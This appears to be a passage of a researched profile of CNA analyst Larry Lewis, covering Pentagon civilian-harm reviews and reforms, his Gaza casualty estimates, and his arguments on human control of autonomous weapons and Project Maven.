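Congress did commission a review, though it covered the Pentagon's civilian casualty procedures in general. The research organisation RAND carried it out with CNA, and Lewis was one of the report's six authors. The team interviewed more than 80 people and examined the military's own casualty assessments and investigations. They finished in February 2021, and RAND published the results a year later as *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022). The review found that the Pentagon had a strong foundation for complying with the law of war, but that its handling of civilian harm after a strike was weak in several areas and varied from one theatre to another.

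The weaknesses were practical. Air forces struggle to see who has died inside a building. Intelligence staff study the enemy, leaving few people to study civilians. Officials dismissed reports of casualties without questioning outside sources enough, and demanded more proof than the Pentagon's stated standard required. When the military did investigate, it treated each case as a separate event, and those involved often never saw the findings. Lewis and Sewall had complained in 2010 that investigators left out facts needed to learn from incidents, and the RAND team found the same problem a decade later.

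McNerney and colleagues recommended a standard report on each incident that would record what happened without the stigma and delay of a formal investigation. They also wanted better data and ranges instead of single estimates. They found the commands unprepared for civilian harm in a war against a major power and recommended planning for it.

In their assessment, McNerney and colleagues also trace Lewis's figure of 58 percent, the share of acknowledged harm in Iraq and Syria that outsiders brought to light, to a Joint Staff review of April 2018. The review covered casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. Their summary does not limit the figure to Iraq and Syria, though most of the acknowledged cases in those years probably came from there.

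The figure is a share of the harm that the military eventually accepted, so it doesn't measure the total harm or how much went unreported. Lewis was arguing against the common military belief that forces know when they have killed civilians, and the figure does refute that belief. Since officials were also too quick to reject outside reports, the true share may well have been higher.

### The 2022 action plan

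In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) credits that strike and a *New York Times* investigation of earlier ones with pushing Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to act. Congress had already required a department-wide policy in 2018, and CIVIC, a group that campaigns for civilians in conflict, notes that work on it began under the first Trump administration.

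Austin's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan had 11 objectives and more than 100 actions over four years. It put specialist staff in the regional commands to map where civilians lived and what they depended on, challenge the assumptions behind proposed strikes, and assess reports of harm. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to train people, collect data and share effective practices. A formal instruction followed in 2023. According to *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026), the instruction required the military to treat a report of harm as credible if it was "more likely than not" true, and gave commanders a range of responses, including condolence payments, medical care and repairs.

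Much of this responds to problems that Lewis and his co-authors had identified. The mapping of civilians addresses the gap in intelligence, and the centre resembles the permanent advocate he proposed in 2013. There is also some direct evidence of influence. The Pentagon made Michael McNerney, the RAND study's lead author, the centre's first director. Lewis has written that his work on another assessment, of civilian harm in the Syrian city of Raqqa, contributed to the plan, and CNA says its recommendations informed the plan. But both are describing their own work, and neither ties a particular provision to Lewis. He was one of many people who had pressed for these reforms for years.

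### Judging Israel's campaign in Gaza

The plan also committed the United States to promoting civilian protection among its partners. Thompson and colleagues cite critics who thought American support for Israel in Gaza made a mockery of that promise. In March 2024, Lewis wrote about Israel's conduct in *Israeli Civilian Harm Mitigation in Gaza*, published by Just Security, in a personal capacity rather than for CNA.

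Lewis was replying to John Spencer, an expert on urban warfare, who had called Israel's army "the gold standard" for avoiding civilian casualties. Spencer pointed to its evacuation orders, its calls and texts to residents, and "roof knocking", in which a small munition on the roof warns people to leave before the real attack. Lewis objected that a list of precautions proves little unless an army checks whether they work. Israel had told more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours and then struck some of the escape routes. Its bombing had crippled the phone network needed to carry the warnings. He also criticised its use of very powerful bombs and its willingness to attack when it expected scores of civilian deaths.

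Lewis then estimated how many civilians died for every 100 air strikes. He started with about 29,200 deaths reported by Gaza's health ministry up to 20 February 2024. He subtracted the 12,000 dead fighters claimed by Israel, a number he thought far too high, and 1,838 deaths that would have occurred anyway. This left "approximately 15,700" civilians killed in 29,000 air strikes, or 54 per 100. The subtraction gives 15,362, or 53 per 100, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

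He compared the rate in Gaza with that of the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Raqqa, where the Pentagon acknowledged 178 civilian deaths in 10,663 strikes, or 1.7 per 100. The monitoring group Airwars counted 744, or 7 per 100. The rate in Gaza was about eight times the Airwars rate.

The comparison is rough because the Gaza total includes people killed by artillery and ground troops, while the calculation divides all the deaths by the number of air strikes alone. Lewis called his figure a lower bound, but that is true only with respect to how many of the dead were fighters. Correcting for other weapons would lower the figure, though they seem unlikely to explain the whole eightfold gap.

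His critics' best argument is against his benchmark. According to an article in War on the Rocks, judging Gaza by Iraq and Afghanistan relies on an idealised view of those wars, and Gaza was a more intense urban campaign than even the battles against Islamic State. Fox, in *Analysis on the rocks*, likewise defends the Israeli army against Andy Milburn, a retired American colonel who blamed permissive targeting for much of the death toll. Lewis grants that Hamas hid among civilians and fought from tunnels. His ratio cannot separate the effect of the difficult battlefield from that of the army's choices, so the case against Israel has to rest on the choices he describes. The critics' point about intensity partly supports him there, because phone calls and roof knocks worked better in 2014, when Israel was bombing far less, and he saw no sign that Israel had adapted these warnings.

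Lewis returned to the subject in November 2025 on a panel at a University of Pennsylvania conference, with Christopher Maier, a former Pentagon official, and the law professors Claire Finkelstein and Geoffrey Corn. They discussed mistakes made in Gaza and elsewhere, and how civilian casualties affect a campaign's legitimacy. Lawfare released the recording in February 2026 as *Lessons for Civilian Harm Mitigation in Urban Warfare, from Gaza and Beyond* (Anderson, Finkelstein et al., 2026).

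### The dismantling of the plan

By then the Pentagon had dismantled most of its civilian-protection programme. Soon after taking office in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the senior commanders to choose between cutting the programme's staff by 65 percent, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing it. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), nine commands chose the 65 percent cut and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". Lewis had found that this kind of error was behind most of the Afghan deaths.

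Hegseth cut far more of the civilian protection staff than the commanders wanted. The staff fell from just under 200 people to about two dozen, and the number at Central Command fell from 16 to one. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine. The center scrapped its database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

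Supporters of the cuts say the programme was unnecessary. The Army's acting secretary called it redundant in February 2025, and other critics argue that the law of war and existing targeting rules already protect civilians. They also say extra oversight could make commanders hesitate when they need to act fast. Hegseth has attacked "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

The claim that the programme was redundant is hard to reconcile with the RAND assessment, which found real gaps in a military that took the law seriously. The fear of hesitation is more reasonable in principle, but the commanders it concerns asked to keep the staff, and Central Command told Hegseth's office that the programme had made its forces "more lethal". The programme barely had time to prove itself, however, which weakens its defenders' case. Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of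 strikes like those that made Lewis's name.

CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's acknowledged civilian death toll for 2025, which excludes its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. Early accounts of the military's investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. Former officials told Allam that the programme's staff would have checked the list of protected sites months earlier. That is plausible, because maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. But these officials were defending their own programme, and the Pentagon had not released its investigation by August.

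The Pentagon's Inspector General reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025, and questioned whether the department was complying with the law. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes the dispute that followed. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, replied that the department had named a responsible official and that the centre still had full-time staff. The Inspector General answered that the law also requires the official and the centre to do specific work.

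What remains of the policy survives mainly because of those laws. Colby and the Army had asked Hegseth to abolish the centre and rescind the 2023 instruction, but both rest on statutes that only Congress can repeal. Obama's yearly report had no such protection when a new president wanted to end it. In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the programme to 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, and the commanders backed him. That September, allied governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians. The United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation, Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

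## Why did Lewis found a centre for AI, and what did he argue there?

Lewis founded CNA's Center for Autonomy and AI after taking part in international talks on autonomous weapons that, in his view, made too little use of evidence from real wars. In 2016, while at the State Department, he joined the US delegation to the CCW talks in Geneva. In his *CNA Statement to UN Group of Government Experts* (2018), he said he had been there "first as a diplomat and now as a scientist", and was surprised that experts so worried about civilian casualties had not looked more closely at how they happen. He made that remark ten months after the centre opened, so it is only indirect evidence of his motive.

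The talks had stalled over what states should do. Some governments thought the existing law of war was enough, and about two dozen wanted to ban autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Almost everyone supported some form of human control but disagreed about what it meant. Some delegates spoke of "meaningful" control, while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### The centre

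CNA launched the centre on 20 October 2017, according to CNA's *Latest News*, five months after Lewis left the State Department. Although Lewis, its director, had made his name studying civilian deaths, the centre's mission was to help the US military use AI and autonomy effectively, not to campaign for restraint. CNA argued that rival powers were pursuing the technology aggressively and that commercial research far exceeded the military's own. It also listed civilian casualties among the dangers.

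CNA named seven staff members, including Andrew Ilachinski, a principal research scientist; Diane Vavrichek, who had written the drone book with Lewis; and Samuel Bendett, who followed Russian military robots. They could also call on the rest of CNA's 600 employees. The centre published reports and a blog and held panel discussions. One of its papers advised the Navy to concentrate its AI spending on a few priorities, because strategists feared that the military would spread the money too thinly.

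Lewis's two main papers of 2018 appeared under the same federal contract, with a notice that the opinions were not necessarily those of CNA or the Navy. The federal government, which paid for the papers, was investing heavily in military AI. It is unclear what the centre cost or whether it had other sponsors.

### The argument of "Redefining Human Control"

Lewis made his main argument in *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018), published that March. He first questioned the assumption that a person who makes the final decision to fire will protect civilians. At a 2017 meeting, an observer had worried that a machine could not tell when an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Lewis replied that soldiers could not always tell either. In several cases in Afghanistan, US troops had lawfully killed people who seemed to threaten them, and learned only afterwards that they were mentally ill or impaired.

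Lewis attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The enemy had attacked the post every day for a week. None of the people wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack, which killed a girl and wounded four other young people. They had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles and had taken off their headscarves to carry it.

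Lewis then argued that many such errors begin long before anyone fires. In his fullest example, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a US Navy jet in Iraq on 2 April 2003. Two F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An early warning aircraft had identified them as friendly, but the Patriot system listed them as unknown and did not connect its own radar track with the friendly one. It then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot.

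Anyone looking for the moment of human control would point to the operator's order. Lewis found several earlier points at which people could have prevented the death:

- Planners placed Patriot batteries in that area and set no safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- The crew of the early warning aircraft did not work towards a picture of the airspace that everyone shared.
- Training and doctrine did not stress that Patriot operators should compare their own data with other sources.
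- Nobody told a higher headquarters, which might have known more, that the battery was about to fire.

Lewis concluded that human control should cover the whole targeting process. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher at VU University Amsterdam, had brought this idea to the Geneva talks in 2016. The Red Cross took a somewhat narrower view. It held that people could exercise control when they developed a weapon, when they activated it and while it operated, and it thought control during operation would probably remain necessary.

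Lewis contributed evidence that earlier control can work. After 2009, ISAF's planners positioned troops and snipers so that they would need artillery or bombs less often. They also studied what civilians in an area normally do, known as its "pattern of life", so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake ordinary behaviour for a threat. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and civilian casualties fell.

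He therefore wanted states to focus on preventing mistaken attacks, by whatever combination of measures worked, instead of on one form of control. He called this combination a safety net. It would include national policies on buying and using the weapons, and practices from Afghanistan such as tactical patience. It would also include new kinds of testing, because a system that learns may not keep behaving as it did in its trials. He thought militaries should first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare, such as under water, or against easily recognised targets, such as missiles, and move to harder settings only after learning from these uses.

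Lewis argued that obeying the law of war would not be enough, and compared it to obeying the rules of the road. An early study had found that self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary ones, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules but could not anticipate other people's bad driving. The figure came from roughly the first million miles of driving and is weak evidence about later cars, but his point does not depend on it.

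Lewis presented the argument at an event in Geneva in April 2018 with Ekelhof and Matt King, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had worked on targeting in Qatar. At the end of that week's meeting, the chairman, Ambassador Gill, suggested a model in which people take part at many stages. CNA's blog described this as a step toward Lewis's position. It is hard to judge how much Lewis influenced Gill's suggestion, since Ekelhof had made the case two years earlier and Lewis credited Britain and the Netherlands with a similar view.

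### Does his evidence answer the case for human control?

Lewis's evidence shows that a human decision to fire is not enough to protect civilians. Those who want a person to control every attack can accept this, because they need only show that such control is necessary. His examples cannot settle whether it is, since he chose them because someone had fired by mistake. To measure how much the final human decision protects civilians, he would also have had to count the attacks that people called off.

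Some of Lewis's own cases support keeping a person involved. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw women's clothing. In the Patriot case, the software made the first mistake and the operator failed to catch it, which could be a reason to give operators more time and better information. Lewis acknowledged that the case involved problems between people and automatic systems, and he wrote that human judgment "remains essential". But he suggested that if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes, the legal duty to take feasible precautions might require armies to use them. He had no casualty rates for such weapons, and recommended that states collect them.

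One objection is that nobody can guarantee autonomous weapons would comply with the law of war. Noel Sharkey raised it at the August 2018 meeting on behalf of ICRAC (2018), a group that campaigns for arms control of robots, and said there was no evidence for the claim that such weapons would be able to comply in future. Lewis's proposal to start with easy settings is a partial answer, because it is easier to tell a missile from a civilian than an insurgent from a farmer. His choice of air defence as one of those settings is less convincing. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes labelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. The crew trusted the label over contradictory data and killed 290 people.

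Human Rights Watch (2018) made a different argument, that it would be legally difficult, and often unfair, to hold a person accountable for something an autonomous robot did that nobody could foresee. Lewis's examples make the contrast with human soldiers less sharp. As he noted, only intentional acts and serious negligence count as war crimes, so a soldier who makes an honest mistake usually faces no criminal charge either. Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, describes the same gap and proposes ways to compensate victims whether or not AI was involved. Still, investigators can ask a soldier what he saw and why he fired, and the military's inquiry into Uruzgan established what the drone crew had told the ground team.

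Other critics object to letting a machine decide to kill at all. Acheson (2018), in *A simple premise*, put the principle as "programmes should not end lives". If letting a machine decide to kill a person wrongs that person, it does so even when the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. Lewis could not answer this objection with casualty data, and he left the moral question open. He cited two philosophers, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who see no moral dilemma if the weapon poses less risk to civilians than human soldiers do, but their view will persuade only people who already think the outcome is what matters.

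Crootof's article also shows that Lewis's central point has lasted. After the strike on the school in Minab, she argued that putting a human in the loop "is not a solution" because people tend to defer to machines. She also argued that the Pentagon needed to fix its process for choosing targets.

### AI risks and AI for protection

Lewis (2018) argued in *AI and Autonomy in War*, published that August, that public debate had focused on the wrong dangers. He compared fears that AI would destroy humanity to a BP rule that employees use lids on their coffee cups. Tony Hayward, who became head of the oil company in 2007, brought in the rule after promising to put safety first. Three years later, BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Lewis was more worried about how armies would test AI, train people to use it and fit it into their operations. He also warned that AI could make targeting decisions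 opaque, as in "signature strikes", where forces attack people because their behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are.

That week he urged the delegates in Geneva to concentrate on narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, because general AI did not exist and might never. This division is now outdated, because generative AI systems handle a wide range of tasks and so do not fit a category that Lewis defined by "specific pre-programmed tasks". By 2026 the Pentagon was in a public dispute with the company Anthropic over Claude Gov, a generative system for defence. According to Crootof, Anthropic had told the Pentagon that its AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Lewis's practical questions about testing and training apply to generative systems too, but treating general AI as a distant prospect no longer makes sense.

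In February 2019 Lewis told Axios that he approved of the strong stance the Pentagon's AI strategy took on "virtuous uses of AI". By December he was disappointed. In an article for War on the Rocks, which CNA quotes in an older biography, he wrote that the Pentagon had "done little to act on promises" to address the safety risks peculiar to AI or to use AI to make war safer.

The Pentagon's written policy later improved somewhat. Crootof writes that its 2022 action plan on civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk. But Just Security reported in 2026 that the department appeared to have no programme dedicated to using AI to protect civilians or comply with the law of war. The assistant that the Pentagon's much reduced civilian-protection centre was developing is a small exception, but it speeds up the assessment of harm that has already happened.

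Lewis gave his most detailed answer to his own complaint in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022). He and Ilachinski asked how armies could use AI to protect civilians, whereas most of the debate had been about how to keep AI from harming them. As in Lewis's Afghan studies, they started with the causes of harm. According to CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, analysts examined more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from 20 years of operations and found that each followed at least one of 12 pathways. Lewis and Ilachinski then looked for existing AI techniques that could interrupt those pathways.

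One proposal was to use AI to give planners more information about civilians' patterns of life, an idea Marguiles (2025) takes up in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*. Social media was another source of warning. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) retells an example from the report of a "cyber recon team" on a training exercise that found signs of a planned ambush in social media posts and steered a unit away from it. RAND wanted the military to look for danger to civilians in the same way.

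In 2018, Lewis suggested that machine learning could help planners foresee the indirect effects of a strike. His example was a bridge over the Euphrates at Raqqa that coalition aircraft had destroyed. The strike itself reportedly killed no civilians, but the bridge carried the city's main water pipe, and an estimated 200,000 people lost access to safe water.

A tool that identified the link between the bridge and the water supply would have given the planners information they may not have had. Uruzgan is a harder test, because analysts there did report children. An AI system that detected the children would have helped only if its warning had reached the soldiers on the ground and they had believed it. Lewis and Ilachinski accepted that military operations will always carry some risk to civilians.

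### What happened when the Pentagon used AI

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known use of AI in targeting. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, calls it arguably the US military's most significant AI project. Maven began in 2017 with software that identified people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took over. In 2018, Lewis cited Maven as the kind of system the Geneva talks should cover, because AI that identifies targets can lead people to make bad decisions even if it doesn't fire weapons itself.

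Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an attack of this kind. The article, a joint investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a book about Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. By Barakat's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was treating the people in it as a threat.

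Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, drawn from Airwars' records of alleged US strikes. The deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from the first two rows.

| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
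| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly two thirds of the increase in deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes and one third to the higher number of deaths per strike. Maven may have contributed to both. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and according to Manson, its first models correctly identified less than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, though she does not give that figure for Somalia specifically.

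The data cannot show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The military no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians, and lower-ranking officers could approve attacks. These changes could explain the whole increase. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare them with the rest. Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

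In a rare exception, the chief technology officer of Central Command said that Maven had helped identify targets for a set of strikes in Iraq. Airwars recorded reports of up to three civilian deaths there, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. One set of strikes is far too little evidence for a comparison.

The Somali figures undermine the assumption that using AI is enough to make strikes safer. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The figures do not refute Lewis, who also wanted AI to analyse patterns of life, but for a different purpose. In *Maven's dawn*, the version that Airwars published, Shabibi writes that Maven's developers wanted it to analyse patterns of life in order to speed up targeting.

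A comparison like Lewis's study of drones and crewed aircraft could settle the matter if the Pentagon recorded which strikes used Maven and matched them with similar strikes without it under the same rules.

An autonomous weapons treaty might not apply to such systems. The week Shabibi's article appeared, states at the CCW were due to decide whether to start negotiating one. The definition they were using covers only a weapon that both selects and attacks its target, so it would leave out Maven, where a person gives the order.

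### Lewis's present post

Lewis directed the centre from its launch. In December 2021 AI Magazine (2021) called him its vice president and director, though CNA's summary of the civilian harm study, dated two months earlier, listed him as a research leader. By November 2025, when he spoke at the University of Pennsylvania, Lawfare described him as a principal research scientist at CNA. Lawfare's contributor page says he leads CNA's programme on civilian harm mitigation, where his colleagues include Marla Keenan, formerly of the Center for Civilians in Conflict. CNA's current biography says he also leads Defense Department projects on AI safety and the responsible use of autonomous systems.

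The centre has probably stopped operating as a separate unit. The same biography says that Lewis founded it, but does not call him its director or name a successor. CNA now files *Redefining Human Control* under its Cyber Research Program. The last clear signs of the centre at work date from late 2021, when its name was still on the letterhead of the civilian harm study. CNA may have since closed it or absorbed it into another programme, but it is unclear when or why.
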